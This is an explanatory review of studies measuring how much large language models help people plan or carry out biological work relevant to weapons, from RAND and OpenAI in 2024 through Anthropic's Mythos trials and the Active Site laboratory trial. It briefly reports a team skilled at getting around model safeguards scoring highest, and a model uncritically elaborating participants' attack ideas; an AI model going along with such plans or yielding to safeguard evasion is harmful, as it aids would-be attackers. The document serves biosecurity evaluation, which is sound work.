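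Participants always know whether they have a model, and those without one may expect to do badly and try less hard. Graders can score answers without being told who had a model, as OpenAI's human graders did in its GPT-4 study. They may still have been able to guess, since LLM help changes how people write. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, answers written with LLM help were about 38 words longer on average and had more step-by-step lists. Length can also raise scores. OpenAI suspected that it had raised completeness scores in its study, because people who search the web don't write down every detail they find, while a model produces long, detailed answers.

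### Ratios and differences

Researchers can express uplift as a difference, which is the AI group's success rate minus the control group's, or as a risk ratio, which is the AI group's rate divided by the control group's. The ratio can be large even when nearly everyone in both groups fails. If 1 per cent of people succeed without AI and 4 per cent succeed with it, the ratio is 4, the same as if the rates were 20 and 80 per cent. But if 1,000 people tried, AI would add 30 successes in the first case and 600 in the second.

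Ratios are also unstable when few people in the control group succeed. If 8 of 20 people succeed with AI and 1 of 20 without it, the ratio is 8. One more success in the control group would cut the ratio to 4, while the difference would only fall from 35 percentage points to 30. When many controls succeed, the ratio cannot be large. If the control group scores 25 per cent, the ratio can be at most 4.

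To estimate how many extra people would succeed with AI, an analyst needs either the difference between the success rates with and without AI, or their ratio and the baseline rate without AI. Real attacks are much harder than a trial's tasks, so the real baseline is probably far lower. Multiplying that lower baseline by the trial's ratio assumes that AI helps by the same factor on the harder task, which the trial can't test.

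### The 2024 studies

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested two LLMs available in the summer of 2023. When OpenAI looked for earlier work comparing an LLM with the internet, it found only this RAND study.

RAND formed 12 teams of three, generally with a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew LLMs. Each team played a malicious group, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, in one of four scenarios and wrote a plan for a biological attack. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. In each scenario, RAND randomly assigned one team to use only the internet and the other two to use an LLM as well.

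Four specialists in biology and four in security then scored the plans for feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They explained their highest and lowest scores to one another before settling on final ones. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the biological and operational scores and took the square root to get a viability score. This gives a lower result than a simple average when a plan is strong on one side and weak on the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was 2.37 rather than the average of 2.88.

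The plans written with an LLM scored 3.30 on average and those written without one scored 3.52. If LLMs made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time (p = 0.64). RAND concluded that the LLMs of the time could not help with planning a biological attack.

The data are too limited to support so strong a conclusion. The published team scores imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with an LLM to 0.8 points better. Twelve plans were too few to detect a modest benefit, but the results make a very large one unlikely, at least for those models with their safeguards on. One of the LLMs refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. A member of one team said that it "just saves time".

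Team members' backgrounds mattered more than whether they had an LLM. RAND added two teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs. Both had access to an LLM, but their plans ranked last and third from last out of 15. Another added team was highly skilled with LLMs, including at getting around their safeguards. It scored 5.24, the highest of any team. Walsh (2024) noted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that this was almost double the average of the corresponding teams.

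The chat logs and interviews showed that the team with the best plan in the study got its biology mainly from careful reading of published research and did not rely on the LLM for its main tactics. Without the logs, readers could easily have taken the plan as evidence that a skilled user can get dangerous help from a model. The team also started late, so only four experts scored its plan, and they skipped the joint discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

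OpenAI published its own study in January 2024, the same month as the RAND comparison. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone worked alone in a supervised session of up to five hours on five tasks, one for each stage from forming an idea to release.

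Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10, and a participant who missed a basic step got no credit for the later steps that depended on it. With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students, and completeness rose by 0.82 points among experts and 0.41 among students. None of these gains was statistically significant. OpenAI found no sign that GPT-4 made people faster or more inventive, and described the result as at most a mild uplift.

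OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects. If individual scores typically vary by about two points around the average, for example, a trial needs roughly 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gain of 0.88 points, and OpenAI had 25. Experts had a larger average gain than students, but the study doesn't show that experts gain more from AI, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4.

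A bigger trial could have made a half-point gain statistically significant without making it important, and OpenAI said the field had no agreed way to decide what size of effect matters. OpenAI chose a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern and counted how many people reached it. More people did so with GPT-4 on almost every task, though again the differences were not statistically significant.

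### Novices with the models of 2025

The Scale AI and SecureBio study, published in February 2026, used stronger models and gave people much more time. Its 57 novices had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered six sets of written questions over two months. These included the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most did a single long task, either from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark or from a virology design exercise that allowed up to 13 hours. People in the AI group could use several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare the models' answers.

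In the main result, novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. The effect is clear and large, but novices with access to some of the best models of the time still failed more than four times in five.

An accuracy of 17 per cent is about 3.4 times an accuracy of 5 per cent, not 4.16 times. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, because the paper labels the confidence interval as one for an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are 5/95, or 0.053, at 5 per cent and 17/83, or 0.205, at 17 per cent. The second figure is 3.9 times the first, and rounding could account for the remaining difference. When AI helps, the odds ratio is always larger than the ratio of the two accuracy rates, so "4.16 times more accurate" slightly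 overstates the gain.

Results differed greatly between tasks, as these scores from the study show:

| Task | Internet only | With LLMs | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 points |
| Dividing a DNA sequence into fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 points |
| Long virology design exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 points |

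The Virology Capabilities Test has the largest ratio but the smallest gain of the three tasks where LLMs helped. On the fragment task, most people with an LLM did well and few people without one did. But only 15 people attempted it, so both numbers would have changed a lot if a couple of them had done better or worse.

LLMs made no significant difference on the virology design exercise. The researchers suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper at the start. If they are right, much of an LLM's benefit on such a task comes from helping a novice find the right source. The instructions also accidentally left out a required part of the final subtask, and the sample was again very small.

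Participants submitted their best guess every 30 minutes, and on most tasks the scores of people with LLMs kept rising while those of the control group barely changed. Each task in OpenAI's study took only 20 to 30 minutes, so the study may have missed gains that come from a longer exchange with a model.

#### Comparisons with experts and with models alone

Experts' scores were available for four of the task sets, and novices with LLMs did better on three. The novices scored 27.7 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, against the experts' 22.2, and 41.3 per cent on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, against 31.0. The experts scored higher on a test of molecular biology, with 32.5 per cent against 25.3. However, the novices had up to an hour and a half for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes and could search the web but not use an LLM. The results therefore don't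 show that AI removes the value of expertise when both groups can use it.

Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. The best model alone scored 49.2 per cent on the molecular biology test, almost twice the score of novices with LLMs, and 60.5 per cent on LAB-Bench, where novices with LLMs scored 42.2 per cent. Many participants evidently failed to get the best answer from the models or did not recognise it. About half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, and participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

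On these tests, a model's score when working alone would usually have overstated what a novice could do with it. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of difficult academic questions, where novices with LLMs scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent. But participants may have had an unfair advantage on this test, because a few had found its questions posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on it early for this reason.

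#### Weak points in the design

Assignment was only partly random. The technical participants were randomly assigned to work with or without LLMs, but the ten who answered the written questions alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order. Alternating kept ability equal across conditions, since the same people were in both, but it left room for other biases, such as harder questions happening to fall in one condition. The order is unlikely to explain an effect this large. The more serious limit is that ten people supplied all the results for six of the eight task sets, and some participants had experience testing or prompting language models. A larger and more typical group might gain less, or more.

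The study also reports that 89.6 per cent of participants with LLMs gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and concludes that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of the questions concern routine laboratory methods, which a model has little reason to refuse. The figure also comes from an automated reading of what participants wrote, and the same process labelled 22 per cent of control participants "LLM refusal", although they weren't supposed to be using an LLM.

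### Trials by developers

AI developers can run these studies before they release a model, with its safeguards switched off, but few have published any. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven companies, lists a trial by Anthropic and none by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI as of July 2025. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 was a year and a half old by then.

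The Anthropic trial tested how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan. The control group used basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the required steps. The Scale AI and SecureBio researchers call the uplift notable and say it was one reason for Anthropic's stricter safeguards on the model, but they also criticise the trial for having so few participants. With groups this small, one or two unusually good planners can shift the average considerably.

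Anthropic's 2026 trials used people with more training than its earlier ones. To test its Claude Mythos Preview model, the company asked biologists with doctorate-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a complete procedure for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. They had 16 hours of working time. Six people had only the internet, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 had Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed. Graders awarded up to 96 points and checked 18 places where a mistake would ruin the procedure.

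Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better procedures than the control group. They made 4.3 critical mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 as notable. Although the uplift in points was substantial, nobody in any group wrote a complete procedure, and the best one still had two critical mistakes.

The size of the gain in points is less certain than the commonly repeated figures suggest. These are 64 per cent of the available points for the Mythos Preview group and 37 per cent for the control group, a ratio of 1.7. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, puts the control group at 27 per cent, which would make the ratio 2.4. The discrepancy may have arisen because Anthropic's chart of these averages also included an earlier trial with its own control group. The system card's text gives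 neither figure. Whichever is correct, the control group's average comes from only a handful of people.

Changes from one model to the next are also hard to interpret. People who used Opus 4.5 in the earlier trial made 5.6 critical mistakes on average, fewer than those who used the newer Opus 4.6, but they had four days to complete the work instead of three. The gap could be due to the extra day, differences between participants or the models themselves.

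Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task on its own, with additional software tools. Its five attempts averaged 4.0 critical mistakes, about the same as the average for the biologists who used the model. Despite their doctorate-level training, the biologists seem to have added little to what the model could write without human help, much like the novices in the Scale AI and SecureBio study.

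In a separate exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological event. Expert graders judged how much the model had contributed to each plan and whether the plan could work. They found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, and they noticed that the model often elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. However, specialists who worked with the same model constructed largely feasible scenarios. This fits other signs that the model amplifies existing expertise more than it substitutes for it.

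#### Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1

Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 describes a similar planning exercise with five teams, each made up of a biologist, someone with operational expertise and a skilled LLM user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages. They reported the least help with acquiring and producing an agent, and every plan still had critical gaps.

Reported uplift is weaker evidence than measured uplift because people are poor judges of what helps them. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, participants most often said explanations of concepts were the most useful kind of help, but analysis of their answers suggested that correcting major errors improved the answers more.

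Anthropic's strongest evidence that Mythos 5 could replace specialist knowledge came from an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists were each paired with an LLM expert for 16 hours. Two of the generalist pairs outscored all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

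Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be true, but there was no group without AI to show how large the advantage would otherwise have been on this task. If all six pairs had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Six pairs are too few to rule out that specialists still had an edge. The comparison also didn't test novices, since every pair had a trained biologist and an LLM expert.

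Anthropic now relies heavily on these small exercises to judge whether a model can help create new weapons. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with the company that this later model probably can't replace the necessary specialists. But it objects that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, who had to grade subjectively, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks.

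### From a better plan to an attack

Measured uplift went from undetectable in 2024 to large in 2026. Better models are very probably part of the reason, but almost everything else about the studies changed too. RAND's teams struggled with models refusing requests, OpenAI's participants spent about three hours in total on five tasks, and participants in the Scale AI and SecureBio study could work with several models for up to 13 hours. Nobody has repeated one large study with the same tasks and similar people on successive generations of models, so there is no reliable measure of how fast uplift is growing.

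The later studies establish that LLMs help people answer difficult biology questions better and help trained biologists write better procedures, but none tested whether anyone could carry out the work. RAND scored only the planning phase. Anthropic says that even with a perfect-scoring procedure, a significant gap would remain between writing it and carrying it out, because the laboratory work described by the procedures in its virus trial is difficult for experts too.

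It is harder to say whether written studies overstate or understate the help an attacker would get. They may overstate it because a confident wrong answer has no consequences for a participant, while an attacker would have to act on it. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, people with LLMs who said they were 100 per cent sure were right only about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those without. If a project depended on five independent decisions, each with a 45 per cent chance of being right, all five would be right about 2 per cent of the time. But written studies may also understate the help, because they don't let participants test their plans. In a laboratory, a person can often see that a step has failed, describe the result to the model and try again.

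The participants also had no intention of hurting anyone. They were paid or assigned to do the work, and one of RAND's teams spent the first page of its attack plan disputing the premise of its scenario. A real attacker might be more persistent and have months to spare, or might be less capable than people who pass a researcher's screening. These studies can't show whether access to a model would make people more willing to attempt an attack.

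## Measuring uplift in the laboratory

Unlike a written exercise, a laboratory study can test whether people can do the work as well as describe it. Few such studies exist, and most were short or had no more than ten participants. The main exception is a randomized controlled trial that Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes it as the largest and longest trial of its kind.

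### How the Active Site trial worked

Active Site recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory skills. Most were undergraduates. About half studied a biological subject and a third studied another science or technical subject, so most had some background in science. They worked alone, for pay, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

A computer program randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and LLMs. The LLM group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with their safety filters switched off. Firewalls blocked LLMs and AI-written search summaries for the control group. Four control participants admitted to occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change any conclusion. Everyone took a four-hour course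 on using LLMs before learning which group they were in.

Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a list of goals and no teacher. They had to find a procedure themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. After a warm-up in pipetting, which means measuring very small volumes of liquid, there were four tasks:

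- cell culture, or keeping human cells alive over several generations
- molecular cloning, or assembling DNA to match a given design
- virus production, using a harmless virus
- measuring the amount of a particular RNA in a sample

The first three are the "core" tasks, which together model the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site kept the tasks separate and used low-risk materials so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous.

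The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Active Site also pre-registered the trial, publicly recording before the work began that the main outcome it would measure was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. Pre-registration prevents researchers from measuring many things and then presenting the most striking one as the result they were looking for.

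The team registered its detailed analysis plan later, but before it knew which results belonged to which group. It also changed some of the thresholds for success. For example, after the sessions had ended, it cut the required amount of virus to a fifth of the original figure because participants had received too little starting material to reach the original target. The changes applied equally to both groups, so they should not favour either one, but they show that the absolute success rates depend on the thresholds the researchers chose.

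Active Site's funders included Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. Each had one representative on the trial's advisory board, but neither controlled the design. In an undated announcement in its *Latest from the FMF*, the Frontier Model Forum says that it and Sentinel Bio are funding a large laboratory study of novices with and without AI. The study's design, safety level and advisory review all match the Active Site trial, so it is almost certainly the same study, even though the announcement uses the future tense. No results from a later trial by these funders appear to be public.

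### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without LLMs (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The planned one-sided test gave no evidence that the LLM group did better (p = 0.76).

| Outcome | Internet only | With LLMs | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Status |
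|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | Pre-registered main outcome |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | Planned secondary outcome |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | Planned secondary outcome |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | Planned secondary outcome |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | Planned secondary outcome |
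| "Typical" task, all data pooled | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | Post-hoc estimate |

Nine people finished the core tasks, more than the success rates for the separate tasks would suggest. If skill at cloning and skill at virus production were unrelated, only about four would have finished, even allowing for the fact that participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production. The same few people evidently tended to succeed at everything. This matters for risk because an attacker might be one of the unusually able few, and an average over 77 people is a poor guide to what they can do.

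#### Planned comparisons

Cell culture gave the best evidence that LLMs helped. With LLMs, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent without them. The p-value was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent, with a p-value of 0.025. That result would be statistically significant on its own, but the team tested four tasks and did not correct for the greater chance of a false positive. The simplest correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. This comparison also leaves out people who missed sessions or quit, which weakens the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

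The LLM group also finished cell culture about six days sooner on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Hong and colleagues had planned the timing analysis as exploratory, and they found no clear difference in speed on the other main tasks.

Each task also had a planned "milestone" to record partial success. More people with LLMs than without reached it in cell culture, cloning and RNA measurement, and the two groups did equally well in virus production. None of these differences was statistically significant. The virus milestone was a poor measure of partial success, since more people in the LLM group passed the final test than reached the milestone.

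#### Post-hoc analysis

So few people completed the harder tasks that Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a post hoc analysis, one they designed after seeing the results. They assumed that LLMs have similar but not identical effects on different laboratory tasks, and they allowed for differences in participants' skill. They could then use results from the easier tasks, which many people completed, to help estimate the effect on the harder ones.

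The model estimates that LLMs multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95 per cent credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95 per cent probability if the model is right, is 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that LLMs help at all is about 86 per cent. For completing the three core tasks, the model gives a ratio of 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site's public summary quotes this range. The upper limit of 2.62 happens to match that of the main comparison, but the two were calculated separately.

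Hong and colleagues conclude that an effect larger than 2.6-fold is unlikely. That is reasonable for an average task but less reassuring for a chain of tasks. If a model helps a great deal with the step that stops most people, the average over all the steps will understate its effect on the whole project. The average can also overstate the effect if the model helps less with that step than with the others, and in this trial cloning was one of the hardest tasks and the only one where the LLM group did worse.

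The researchers also split the four main tasks into smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, and behind only in completing cloning. (Active Site's summary groups the steps differently and counts 16 of 17.) The steps are not independent, because someone who never starts a task fails every step in it. A group that starts more tasks can therefore stay ahead at every later step. A model that takes the order of the steps into account gives a probability of between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task, that LLMs helped people get further. LLMs probably helped people to start tasks and make progress, but the trial does not show that this led to more finished projects.

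### How large an effect the trial could detect

A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The Active Site trial had little power to detect a moderate effect on its main outcome, because far fewer people succeeded than its designers had expected.

Suppose that LLMs double the completion rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. In groups of 76, about five people would finish without LLMs and ten with them. The observed gap would vary by chance from trial to trial around its true value of 6.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.8 points. Under a common statistical test, the result would be significant only if the gap exceeded about 8 points, which would happen in about 39 per cent of trials. Active Site used a stricter test, more suitable for such small numbers, which would detect the doubling in only about 29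 per cent of trials.

If LLMs instead raised completion fivefold, to 33 per cent, the expected gap would be about 26 percentage points, and either test would detect it about 99 per cent of the time. Between these extremes, Hong and colleagues calculate a power of 36 per cent if LLMs doubled the odds of success and 73 per cent if they tripled them.

With five completions in the control group, the LLM group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result. A trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from this baseline would need about 350 people in each group. The designers had relied on pilot work that suggested completion rates of about 19 per cent without LLMs and 40 per cent with them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, found that the specialists and practised forecasters it surveyed were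 also too optimistic.

The trial therefore makes a very large relative effect unlikely but does not distinguish a doubling from no effect. It is more informative about the absolute difference. The control group did better by 1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 9.9 points worse with LLMs to 6.9 points better. Even a 6.9-point improvement would mean only about seven more novices in every hundred completing the core tasks in the time available.

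LLMs of the same generation helped novices much more on written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by about four. If they had multiplied the odds of completing the core laboratory tasks by as much, 17 or 18 people in the LLM group would have finished instead of four, and a trial of this size would usually detect an effect that large.

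### Why the models did not help more

There are four main explanations, and more than one can be true: the work depends on practical skill that a chatbot cannot teach, the models gave wrong advice, participants used the models badly, or eight weeks was too short. These explanations have different implications for the future, since better models would correct bad advice but might do little for someone with poor manual skills.

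#### Tacit knowledge

Many biologists would expect written instructions to be of limited use. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and by failing many times under supervision. A University of Cambridge article on biological threats says that weapons developers cannot avoid repeated real-world testing, and that moving from design to physical work is a significant obstacle.

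Some of the trial's results support this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey sterile technique or what healthy cells look like better than text.

But cell culture depends heavily on manual skill, and participants did better on it than on any other main task. The researchers had expected it to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the control group succeeded without a mentor or an LLM. The success rate was much lower for cloning, which participants do partly on a computer. If manual skill were the main obstacle in every task, cell culture would probably have had the lower success rate.

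Some specialists think AI has already overcome the barrier. An 80,000 Hours interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange includes a chapter called "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier". A summary of the interview, *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, cites models' high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test as evidence. But the test covers only working out why an experiment failed, not the manual skill needed to repeat it correctly, so the scores don't show whether a novice could carry out a model's advice.

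#### Wrong advice

The participants' conversations with the models show that many participants never reached the point where their manual skill would be tested. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants with LLMs seem to have noticed, since they came to think the models less helpful between the second and eighth weeks. Over the same period, participants without LLMs grew more confident that one would have helped.

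The most detailed evidence comes from *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND published in November. It uses the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to reconstruct what people in the LLM group did on the cloning task. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right components from a set and a suitable way to join them. An LLM should be particularly good at helping with these decisions, because they are made on paper.

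In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the LLM group requested materials and 56 requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. This made it look as though most people had a sound plan and then failed at the bench, where about 21 per cent of those who had requested the right materials succeeded.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had asked for several components, only some of them right, and according to their notebooks, they then often used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a combination that could not work, and another four had the right components but chose the wrong way to join them. The other 29 had a workable plan and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41 per cent.

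If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41 per cent of them had completed the cloning task, about 25 would have succeeded. That is 32 per cent of the LLM group, compared with 18 per cent of the control group. The true figure would probably be lower, because people who spotted or avoided the models' mistakes may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those with unworkable plans might have failed in the laboratory anyway.

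The reanalysis shows that bad planning was a major cause of failure at this step, but not that the models made people's plans worse, because its counts cover only the LLM group. Hong and colleagues report that both groups requested the right materials at similar rates, but the reanalysis shows that this measure misses many mistakes. A similar count for the control group would help settle the question. SecureBio also has an interest in the answer, since the trial's result raised doubts about the ability of written tests like its own to predict practical help.

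Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better. The trial is therefore a weak guide to how much today's models can help a novice. How much more novices would achieve with the newer models is still unknown, because no large trial has yet tested this and correcting one kind of error may only expose the next obstacle.

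#### Weak use of the models

Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the units of text that models process). Forty per cent of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of cells or equipment might have helped a model diagnose a problem. The short training course covered the use of images, but its examples did not come from the study tasks.

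Luca Righetti, another of the trial's authors, wrote in an essay for the AI evaluation organisation METR that a trial like this measures the combined effect of what the model can do and how well people can get it to do it. Novices may take months to learn to use a model well, and other companies may need as long to build helpful tools around it. A trial that starts when a model is new could therefore underestimate its eventual effect.

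The data do not clearly support the idea that participants used the models too little to benefit. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and neither were people who uploaded more images. This is weak evidence because participants were not randomly assigned to heavy or light use, and people who are struggling may ask for more help, which would hide any benefit. A better test would compare a group trained thoroughly in using LLMs for laboratory work with a group given only basic training.

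#### Too little time

Half of the LLM group had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, and half of the control group by day 45. Participants could begin virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, the RNA task did not open until session 23, and the trial lasted just over eight weeks. Many participants may therefore have run out of time. If so, a longer trial could have turned the LLM group's faster progress into more completed projects, but it would also have given the control group time to catch up.

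A real attacker might have many months, but would also have to do things that the trial left out. Participants did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. The cloning task was simpler than most real cloning work, and Active Site says that the harmless virus it used is generally considered easier to make than influenza. The share of novices who could make a dangerous virus in eight weeks would therefore almost certainly be much lower than the trial's 5 to 7 per cent completion rate.

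Bad advice has the strongest direct support of the four explanations, at least for cloning, because the transcripts and notebooks show people following plans that could not work. The trial does not distinguish well between the other three. Participants chose which tasks to attempt and when, and could start some only after completing others. Differences between tasks could therefore come from skill, timing or the choice of what to work on.

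### The Los Alamos pilot

Before Active Site published its results, researchers at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory reported a much smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). They recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. All ten had about three days to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, and anyone who failed could try again.

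On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished all three days' work, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in o1's favour would occur by chance about one time in four. After two attempts, four people with o1 and three without it had finished. Chemical analysis then confirmed the protein in samples from three people in the o1 group and two in the control group. In groups this small, a difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

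Staff also helped people who got stuck, so that everyone got as far as possible. This made the study safer and more informative about each step, but it probably helped the control group too, which could have hidden part of the model's effect. The researchers concluded that the results were consistent with uplift but did not establish its size.

The pilot's observations are more useful than its success rates, and exam questions would not have revealed them. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features. The researchers had expected this to suit untrained people, but the volunteers found it distracting and mostly used text instead. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have. The later model, o1, did not seem to have this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

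Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude from their experience that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that the outcomes are too hard to measure. They propose instead recording exactly what goes wrong at each step, and letting every participant attempt each step even if they failed the one before. Researchers could then turn the most revealing moments into tests for new models, which would be much cheaper than running a new study.

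The reanalysis of the Active Site trial supports half of this argument, because the transcripts and notebooks explained the cloning failures far better than the success rates had. But descriptions alone cannot show how often something happens or whether people would have managed just as well without AI. From the Los Alamos results, it is reasonable to guess that a reasoning model greatly improves a novice's first attempt. The larger trial, which used stronger models and harder tasks, shows why testing that guess requires a proper control group and many more people.

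The two studies also show how hard it is to choose a task of suitable difficulty. The Los Alamos task was too easy to show much uplift, since most of the control group eventually finished it. Active Site's core tasks were so hard that almost everyone failed, with or without LLMs. Neither team could have known this without testing many people, and both recommend more preliminary work or added constraints to get the difficulty right.

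### Novices or trained users

Some critics object that both studies tested the wrong people. A laboratory technician or a doctoral student can ask a model better questions than a beginner can, and may lack only one or two of the skills a project requires. A model could fill those gaps, and make such a person dangerous, long before it could guide a beginner through the whole project. If so, a trial that finds no effect on novices offers little reassurance, and a large effect on novices would appear too late to serve as a warning.

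The main argument for studying novices is that there are many more of them than experts. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would carry out a mass attack if able to. A country of 300 million people would have about 300 such people, while a group of 200,000 people with biology doctorates would have 0.2 on average. The experts would pose the greater danger only if each of their attempts were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice's.

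A ratio that large is possible for a task as difficult as making and releasing a dangerous virus. If a novice with AI succeeded once in 10,000 attempts and an expert succeeded once in five, the expected number of successful attacks would be 0.03 from the novices and 0.04 from the experts. A small change in either success rate would reverse the order. The comparison also assumes that intent is equally common in both groups, which nobody has measured. It is therefore unclear which group matters more, and assessing the risk requires evidence about both. People with partial training also far outnumber people with doctorates, and a model's help may make the biggest difference for them.

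In the Active Site data, prior biology experience did not significantly change how much LLMs helped with cell culture. But even the most experienced participants had spent no more than two weeks doing this kind of work, so the result cannot be extended to people with years of practice. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned experts to do physical laboratory work with or without an LLM.

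A trial with experts would be harder to run than one with novices. Righetti points out that teams of experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure. Experts also differ more from one another than novices do. A recent graduate and a professor with 20 years of experience may both count as experts, and in a small trial such differences could easily hide a model's effect.

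Researchers could reduce this last problem by comparing each expert's performance on one task with an LLM and a similar task without it, but what the experts learned from the first task could help them with the second. Most experts would succeed at routine tasks either way, so researchers would have to measure time or mistakes instead. A realistic test of the tasks that matter most for security could create something dangerous, so any expert trial would need harmless substitutes and stricter oversight.

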